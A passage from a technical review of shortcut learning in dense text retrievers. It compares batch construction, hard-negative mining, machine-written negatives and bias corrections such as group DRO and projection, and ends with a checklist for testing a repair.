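|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | +19.9% | +17.7% | −117.2% | +51.0% |
| MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% | −37.7% | −17.2% |
| Human text | −16.5% | +96.4% | −10.0% | +43.7% |
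| Machine-written text | −57.1% | −49.7% | −16.7% | −5.7% |

The first two rows match the findings of Huang and colleagues. Retrievers trained without labels had no consistent preference, and those trained on MS MARCO preferred machine-written text. In both studies, training on MS MARCO could also weaken an existing preference for machine-written text, as it did for E5 on SciFact.

The Contriever results are more reliable than the E5 results. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO lowered E5's nDCG@5 for human documents on NQ320K from 52.6% to 21.7%, so E5's preferences may partly reflect a failed training run. SciFact has only 300 test queries, and Contriever's −25.5% there comes from about 72 queries where it ranked a relevant human document first and 93 where it ranked a relevant machine-written one first.

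Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation on individual pairs of passages. They attached BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever and checked how often the passage with lower perplexity received the higher relevance score. For the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, this happened in only 46.1% of SciFact pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, although the retriever preferred machine-written text. This result counts against the idea that retrievers favor text they can easily predict. But fine-tuning may have changed the retriever so much that BERT's layer no longer gives meaningful predictions. In that case, the result is weak evidence about perplexity as measured by an ordinary language model.

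The two studies differ most on Natural Questions. Xion and Nejdl found that all four of their models preferred human text after training on the human version of NQ320K, with values from +32.6% to +96.4%. Huang and colleagues found that a DPR model trained only on Natural Questions preferred machine-written text on all 14 datasets, with an average ΔNDSR@5 of −0.263.

The choice of negatives could explain part of this disagreement. DPR's training used BM25 negatives from all of Wikipedia, and these may read less like answers than the relevant passages do. Xion and Nejdl don't state which negatives they used. If they used only in-batch negatives, training would have done little to teach their models a preference for machine-written text.

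That would not explain why the models came to prefer human text so strongly. They may have learned to recognise particular passages. NQ320K has about 307,000 training questions for 110,000 documents, so some documents probably answer both training and test questions, and the models trained on the human versions of those documents. Contriever's switch to −49.7% after training on the machine-written copies fits this explanation. Someone could test it on only the questions whose documents never appeared in training. To test the role of the negatives, they could train the same model on Natural Questions twice, once with in-batch negatives and once with BM25 negatives from the whole collection.

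## Choosing batches, negatives and corrections

Someone who has traced a shortcut to the training procedure can change the batches, change the negatives or correct the finished model. Changing the batches usually takes the least work, because it only reorders the same training pairs.

### Batches from a single source

In *Nomic Embed*, Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024) trained an open embedding model on about 235 million text pairs from 29 datasets. They drew each batch of 16,384 pairs from a single dataset to discourage what they call "source-specific shortcuts". All the documents in such a batch share a source, so recognising it doesn't help the model reject negatives.

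Snowflake tested the effect while developing its Arctic Embed models. Merrick (2024), in *Embedding and Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining*, reproduces the result, measured by nDCG@10 on SCIDOCS during training. Single-source batches of about 4,000 pairs eventually scored higher than mixed batches of about 16,000, and single-source batches of 16,000 scored highest. The advantage appeared only after the first few hundred steps.

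Removing a shortcut could explain this result, but so could harder negatives. Suppose a dataset supplies 10% of the training pairs. A query from that dataset is compared with about 1,600 negatives from the same dataset in a mixed batch of 16,000, and with about 4,000 in a single-source batch of 4,000. The single-source batch contains more of these similar documents for any dataset that makes up less than a quarter of the training data. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the retriever stopped using the source as a cue.

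A developer can separate the two explanations by training two retrievers on the same mixed batches. One trains as usual, and the other is masked, so that the loss for each query leaves out documents from other datasets. Both see the same negatives from the query's own dataset, so only the reward for recognising the source differs. The developer can then put all the collections into one index and test queries whose answers lie in a collection that their wording doesn't suggest. If the masked retriever does better on these queries, the other one had learned a source shortcut from the mixed batches.

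Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ovis-Embedding*, apply the same reasoning to a model for text, images, video and audio. They warn that in a mixed batch a model may tell candidates apart by medium, sentence length or style instead of meaning. They train first on mixed batches, then on small batches that each come from one dataset. One update can still average over several such batches from different datasets, which they say reduces forgetting. Training also runs faster because examples from one dataset usually have the same number of candidates.

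Zhu and colleagues report that single-source batches improved performance across benchmarks, and that the gain grew with batch size. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% on MMEB-v3, a benchmark of 190 tasks, compared with 53.3% for the next best model. But that lead comes from the whole training method, which also includes learning from stronger models, and they don't isolate the effect of the batches in any of their tables.

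Single-source batches never compare documents from different datasets, so training leaves the relative scores of those documents undetermined. This matters if the search engine covers several collections. An initial stage with mixed batches, like the one in Ovis-Embedding, is one way to deal with this.

Romero, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond instruction-conditioning, MoTE*, found another drawback of single-source batches. They trained an embedding model with single-source and with mixed batches, keeping all other settings the same. Mixed batches gave the better average because they did better on classification and clustering, while single-source batches did better on tasks that depend on fine differences in meaning. The clustering result makes sense, since grouping texts by subject requires broad distinctions that training on single-source batches doesn't reward.

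They then used single-source batches for the retrieval data and mixed batches for the rest. Compared with using mixed batches throughout, this raised the retrieval score from 46.5 to 47.5 and left the clustering score almost unchanged (42.8 and 42.9). They also changed the temperature for the clustering data, so the batches may not explain the whole difference.

Zhu and colleagues say single-source batches consistently helped with classification and clustering too. Their model had first trained on mixed batches, so it may already have learned the broad distinctions. For a model that only does retrieval, both studies favor single-source batches. A developer whose model has other uses should test those separately.

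### Clustered batches

Merrick wanted to know whether even narrower batches would help. He took about half a million question-passage pairs from MS MARCO and discarded the labelled negatives. He used an existing embedding model to turn the texts into vectors and divided them into ten clusters with k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points. Each batch then came from one cluster. In one version he clustered the passages and in another the queries. These are some of the nDCG@10 scores, in percent, for BERT models trained on each kind of batch:

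| Dataset | Ordinary batches | Passage clusters | Query clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 32.86 | 33.58 | 33.48 |
| FiQA | 24.05 | 25.15 | 25.14 |
| FEVER | 66.02 | 67.38 | 64.72 |
| Climate-FEVER | 20.35 | 19.72 | 19.37 |
| SCIDOCS | 14.05 | 13.76 | 13.79 |
| SciFact | 57.70 | 55.75 | 56.74 |
| Average of 15 datasets | 39.23 | 39.50 | 39.28 |

Passage clusters raised the score by 0.7 points on MS MARCO, the training dataset, but by only 0.3 on average. They helped on 11 datasets and clearly hurt on three. Query clusters helped on eight and hurt on seven. The average gains are small enough that they could be due to variation between training runs.

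The training loss was much higher with clustered batches, so the negatives were harder. But the clusters were loose: in two of the ten passage clusters, the passages were less similar to each other on average than passages from the whole dataset. Merrick suspects that the gain on FiQA, a finance dataset, came from clusters that happened to resemble it, such as one about prices. If so, the gain came from training on relevant material and would not be evidence about shortcuts. He also mentions a gain of about one point when training on more than 100 million pairs with hundreds of clusters, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

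Narrower clusters bring more false negatives and remove the reward for recognising topics. A developer who tries them should also train on some ordinary batches and check whether the retriever can still find the right topic in a large collection.

### Where to mine negatives

Harder batches still contain only documents that are right for some query. To train a retriever on the rest of the collection, a developer has to search it for negatives, and the search method affects what the retriever learns.

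BM25 is the cheapest option, but a retriever trained only on BM25 negatives may learn to penalise shared words. Adding in-batch negatives counteracts this.

Kim and Kim got their best results by mining negatives with the retriever being trained, but this requires repeated indexing. The approach resembles classifier training methods that train one model, treat the examples it gets wrong as likely exceptions to a shortcut, and give them more weight when training a second model.

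Many developers find negatives with a single search, using a different embedding model that is already trained. Nussbaum and colleagues retrieved the 20 most similar documents for each query this way and used seven as negatives; using more brought no significant improvement. This takes less compute than repeated mining, but the negatives reflect the other model's mistakes. If that model doesn't share the shortcut, its top results may contain few of the passages needed to correct the shortcut.

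### False negatives

A false negative penalises a relevant passage and can also teach a shortcut. If two passages answer a question equally well but annotators labelled only one, the retriever can't separate them by relevance. It can lower its loss only by using some other difference, such as an encyclopedic opening or the source of the passage. Reducing false negatives therefore also removes some of the reward for learning a relevance prior.

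There are several ways to do this:

- **Random choice among the top results.** Nussbaum and colleagues got better results by drawing their seven negatives at random from the top 20 than by taking the first seven.
- **Skipping the top ranks.** Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report*, took mined negatives from ranks 10 to 30.
- **A limit on the score.** According to Merrick, the Arctic Embed developers found that negatives below a maximum similarity worked better than the hardest ones. Other developers set the limit relative to the score of the right document.
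- **Masking.** For classification data, Yu and colleagues leave a negative out of the loss if it has the same label as the query.
- **Relabelling.** A large language model reads the query with the candidates and decides which ones are relevant. Thirukovalluru, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Batch Barrier (B3) of Contrastive Learning via Smart Batch Mining*, mention Gecko, an embedding model whose developers relabelled both positives and negatives in this way.

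Skipping the top ranks or limiting the score when choosing negatives can preserve a shortcut. Suppose a conversational retriever ranks passages highly because they resemble the earlier turns. Training on those passages as negatives would correct it, but a filter based on the same retriever's scores removes them. Relabelling avoids this because it depends on the passage's content, though it costs more and the language model makes its own mistakes. Before using a filter, a developer should read a sample of what it removes, including cases where the suspected cue points to the wrong passage.

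Filtering training pairs for correct matches carries a similar risk. Nussbaum and colleagues discarded a pair unless the document was among the two closest to its query in a sample of a million. When a small embedding model measured closeness, this filter regularly removed correct pairs that shared few words. Keeping it would have made word overlap a more reliable cue in the remaining data, so they switched to a larger model.

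### Building batches from hard examples

B3, the method that Thirukovalluru and colleagues propose, gets hard negatives without adding documents. It puts examples that are hard for each other into the same batch:

1. An existing embedding model ranks all the right documents in the training data for each query.
2. B3 skips the top ranks, which probably include false negatives, and keeps the next 100. For retrieval tasks, it skips 30.
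3. These rankings form a graph that links each example to its 100 candidates.
4. A graph algorithm divides the examples into clusters of equal size, with as many links as possible inside the clusters.
5. Each batch combines several random clusters. With clusters of 32, a batch of 512 contains 16 of them.

They tested B3 on 36 tasks that combine images and text. These are the average accuracies, in percent, for a model with 2 billion parameters and a batch size of 1,024:

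| Training | Retrieval tasks | Classification tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 66.33 | 66.47 | 65.35 |
| Random batches and five mined negatives per query | 68.63 | 66.99 | 67.14 |
| B3 | 70.55 | 66.89 | 67.87 |
| B3 and five mined negatives per query | 70.85 | 67.00 | 68.10 |

B3 beat random batches supplemented with mined negatives, using about half the training compute. Its lead over plain random batches exceeded 14 points with small batches and shrank to about 2.5 points at a batch size of 1,024, as expected if small random batches rarely contain a hard negative. The benefit was much larger for retrieval than for classification.

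Filling a whole batch of 512 from one cluster scored slightly lower than using clusters of 32 (67.3 versus 67.6). Using a stronger model for the initial ranking made almost no difference. The ranking takes extra computation only once, before training.

Thirukovalluru and colleagues left text-only training with B3 for future work. In text experiments by Dutta and colleagues, B3 did slightly worse than random batches, while methods that rebuilt the batches during training did better. A developer of a text retriever should therefore compare B3 with a method that regroups the examples every epoch.

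### Machine-written negatives

A language model can write negatives when a search finds too few good ones. Yu and colleagues used one to write about 30% of the hard negatives for QZhou-Embedding and mined the rest. They would have generated more if it had cost less. In August 2025, QZhou-Embedding ranked first on the English and Chinese versions of MTEB, a widely used collection of embedding tests.

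Such negatives can introduce a new cue. Suppose that a language model wrote 30% of the negatives in a dataset but only 5% of the right documents. By the formula for the best contrastive score, a machine-written document then has a disadvantage of

$$\ln\frac{0.30/0.70}{0.05/0.95} \approx 2.1$$

compared with an otherwise identical human-written one. This is the reverse of source bias. If none of the right documents are machine-written, the formula sets no limit on the penalty.

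QZhou-Embedding's benchmark scores don't show whether it learned this cue. Yu and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase queries and right documents, mostly in smaller datasets, which would reduce the difference in those datasets. But each batch came from a single dataset, so the balance has to hold within every dataset, not just on average across the whole training collection.

One remedy is to have the same language model rewrite the right documents too. Another is to change as little of the text as possible. Zhu and colleagues take a document that meets all the conditions in a query and replace only the part that meets one of them. The resulting negative has almost the same style as the original.

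A developer can check for leftover cues by training a classifier to separate the right documents from the negatives without using the query. This is a partial-input test of the training data. If the classifier does much better than chance, the documents contain cues that identify the right ones without the query.

### Negatives that differ by a few words

Negatives that change only a small part of a document can damage a retriever, even though they seem ideal for forcing it to read closely. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied sentences whose meaning changes with a small edit, such as adding "not" or swapping who did what to whom. Dense retrievers tend to give the two versions similar vectors. The researchers added such negatives to the training of four retrievers and tested them on NanoBEIR, a small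 version of the BEIR collections, which were not used in training.

Retrieval got worse every time. Mean nDCG@10 fell by 8–9% for the small models and by up to 40% for the medium-sized ones. The training only partly separated the edited sentences from the originals.

McCoy and colleagues had taught BERT to recognise such swaps with extra training examples, but BERT read both sentences together. A dense retriever has to represent the difference in separate vectors. Moving two nearly identical sentences far apart may use up room needed for topic and other broad features. Ralev and colleagues took the idea for their tests from geometric results about the limits of cosine similarity.

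They suggest using the dense retriever only to find candidates and leaving close comparisons to a second model. They tried two kinds, both based on the similarities between individual tokens in the query and the document. MaxSim, ColBERTv2's scoring rule, ranked candidates very well but failed to reject the edited sentences. A small transformer that read the whole grid of similarities separated them reliably.

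Their result doesn't apply to hard negatives in general. Mined passages usually differ from the right one in many ways, and they improved retrieval in several of the studies above. Zhu and colleagues also included edited documents in a much larger mixture, and their model came within half a point of the best on NanoBEIR. But on a test of queries with several conditions, it came third of five models, 8 points behind the best. A developer who needs a retriever to notice small changes should add edited negatives gradually and stop if ordinary retrieval gets worse.

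### The trade-off between topic and style

Hard negatives weaken shortcuts based on topic, because the wrong documents are also on topic, but they can strengthen shortcuts based on style if they come from a pool that is written differently from the right documents. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, adding mined negatives improved retrieval but also strengthened the preference for machine-written text.

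| Negatives | Effect on topic shortcuts | Effect on style shortcuts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in-batch | Encourage them | Don't reward them | Little left to learn once topics are easy |
| In-batch, from one source or cluster | Weaken them | Don't reward them | Broad distinctions may suffer |
| Mined from the whole collection | Weaken them | Can reward them | Many false negatives |
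| Mined from other queries' right documents | Weaken them, but with easier negatives | Don't reward them | No practice on documents that are never right |
| Machine-written | Weaken them | Can penalise machine-written text | Cost, and possible damage from very small edits |

Single-source batches, clusters and B3 all take their negatives from the correct documents for other queries. They make the task harder without changing the pool of candidates, so they are a sensible first choice when style is the main concern. They leave out navigation pages and other documents that are never correct for any training query, so the retriever also needs some negatives from the whole collection.

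A developer can reduce the style cue by choosing which mined negatives to keep. Suppose 80% of the right documents have a certain style but only 50% of the mined candidates do. Out of 1,000 candidates, the developer keeps all 500 that have the style and a random 125 of those that don't. The style now occurs in 80% of the negatives as well, so on average, favoring that style no longer lowers the loss. The developer has to discard 375 of the mined negatives, more than a third.

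This is a prediction from the formula, and someone should test it on a real retriever before relying on it. It would also be a mistake for a property that does make documents less useful, such as garbled text, so the developer has to decide which differences the retriever should ignore.

### Corrections for a known cue

Image classification researchers have developed several methods to reduce a model's reliance on a known cue. Most of these methods need labels that show which examples contain the cue.

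**Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains a model for its worst group instead of its average. Each group $g$ has a weight $w_g$, and after every step the weight grows with the group's loss $L_g$:

$$w_g \leftarrow \frac{w_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h w_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

Training then lowers the weighted sum of the losses. Suppose a conversational retriever has a loss of 1.0 on questions where the right passage changes and 0.2 on the others. With equal starting weights and $\eta = 0.5$, the first group's weight rises from 50% to 60% after one step and to 88% after five if the losses stay the same.

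As with other kinds of reweighting, the extra weight has little effect once a large model has memorised the rare group. In retrieval, easy negatives also keep the loss close to zero for both groups, so group DRO has almost no loss to reweight until the developer adds harder negatives. The retriever COCO-DR used a related method that gives more weight to high-loss clusters of similar queries. But these clusters were not defined by a suspected cue, and in the combined test by Fayyaz and colleagues, COCO-DR still nearly always chose the document without the answer.

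**Last-layer retraining**, also called deep feature reweighting, retrains only the final layer of the biased model, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. This works if the earlier layers still represent the intended cue, as they mostly did in the experiments by Tsoy and Konstantinov. Delzer and Bender report that the method's developers matched group DRO with a balanced set a quarter of the size of the training data. The smallest group limits how large a balanced set can be. Waterbirds has only 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, so a balanced set from its four groups would contain at most 224 pictures.

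A dense retriever has no classification layer, but a developer could freeze both encoders and train a matrix $W$ that maps each query vector $q$ to $Wq$. Only the queries change, so the document index stays valid and the experiment takes little compute. The matrix can't recover information that the query vector has lost. If training $W$ on plenty of balanced data doesn't help, the encoder probably needs retraining.

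**Projection** removes the cue's direction from the model's internal vectors. One version, P-ClArC, finds the direction $v$ from examples with and without the cue. For a cue that is either present or absent, the estimate that Delzer and Bender recommend is simply the difference between the two groups' average vectors. P-ClArC then gives every example the same value along $v$, taken from the average vector $z$ of the examples without the cue. For a document vector $d$ and $v$ of length one, the corrected score is

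$$q^{\top}d' = q^{\top}d - (q^{\top}v)(v^{\top}d) + (q^{\top}v)(v^{\top}z).$$

The last term is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking. With dot-product scores, P-ClArC is therefore equivalent to the projection that reduced source bias in Huang and colleagues' work, and it carries the same risk of removing useful information. Examples with and without the cue should match in content, or $v$ will also include content differences.

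**RR-ClArC** retrains the model with a penalty on its sensitivity to $v$. In a dense retriever, the score changes along $v$ at a rate of $q^{\top}v$, so the penalty would be

$$\lambda\,(q^{\top}v)^2.$$

This would teach the query encoder to ignore the direction. If the document encoder also trains, the cue may move to a different direction, so the developer would have to re-estimate $v$ periodically.

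**Counterfactual knowledge distillation** (CFKD) creates new training examples by editing images just enough to change the model's answer. A person or an unbiased model then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit must have changed a spurious cue, and the edited image goes into the training data with its original label. CFKD needs no group labels. It can help even when the cue always matches the label in the original data, because it adds examples where the cue doesn't match.

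For a retriever, the equivalent would be to edit documents until their rank changes, check whether their relevance has changed, and train on the cases where it hasn't. Finding good edits would be harder than with images, since a fluent rewrite can change several properties at once.

### How the corrections compare

Delzer and Bender compared these five methods on artificial and real image datasets. They chose difficult conditions, with little data and a very strong spurious correlation in both the training and validation sets. They ran the methods that need group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps.

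CFKD was the most consistently effective method. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions, including CFKD and the two ClArC methods, generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The need for group labels was a serious obstacle because people often can't label enough examples by hand.

There are reasons to be cautious about this ranking. Bender helped to develop CFKD, and the judge in CFKD supplies information about the right answer that the other methods don't receive. For consistency, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to models that were already biased, although developers normally use it from the start of training. They note that earlier benchmarks gave mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes did as well as methods designed to remove shortcuts.

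Projection is the only one of the five with direct evidence in dense retrieval:

| Correction | What the developer needs | Status in retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Matched documents with and without the cue | Reduced source bias in five retrievers |
| Group DRO | Queries labelled by whether the cue points to the right document | A related weighting exists, but untested for a named cue |
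| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set of queries | Untested as a repair for shortcuts |
| RR-ClArC | The cue's direction, and retraining | Untested |
| CFKD | Edited documents and a reliable judge | Untested in this form |

Projection and a retrained query matrix are therefore worth trying first because they are quick and easy to undo. If they help but much of the problem remains, the developer has evidence that the cue matters and a reason to put more work into new negatives or edited training data.

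If nobody has labelled the cue, the model's behavior during training may help find the exceptions. Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked training pictures by how often a model learned and then forgot them. On Waterbirds, this ranking found the exceptions with an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random order. On another dataset, MetaShift, it was barely better than random (35.9% compared with 30.4%).

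They also found that selecting difficult examples could make a training set less biased without making the model trained on it reliably more robust. Better-balanced data is therefore a reason to expect improvement, but only testing the retrained model can confirm it.

### Checking a repair

1. **Record the starting point.** Before changing anything, measure performance separately on queries where the suspected cue points to the right document and queries where it doesn't.
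2. **Train a fair control.** Change one thing at a time and repeat each version with several random seeds. If the repair makes the negatives harder, include a control whose negatives are equally hard but don't counter the cue.
3. **Test the cue directly.** Repeat the partial-input test or the document pairs that exposed the shortcut. For a partial-input test, retrain the version with the missing input on the new negatives too.
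4. **Compare the two groups of queries.** A similar reduction in failures on both suggests a general improvement. A shortcut repair should help most where the cue points to the wrong document.
5. **Look for new shortcuts.** Check style, length, word overlap and machine-written text, and look for a preference in the opposite direction.
6. **Check ordinary retrieval on each dataset.** Include collections unlike the training data, because an average can hide losses like those in Merrick's test.
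7. **Keep some test queries until the end.** They should include enough exceptions to measure and play no part in choosing the settings.
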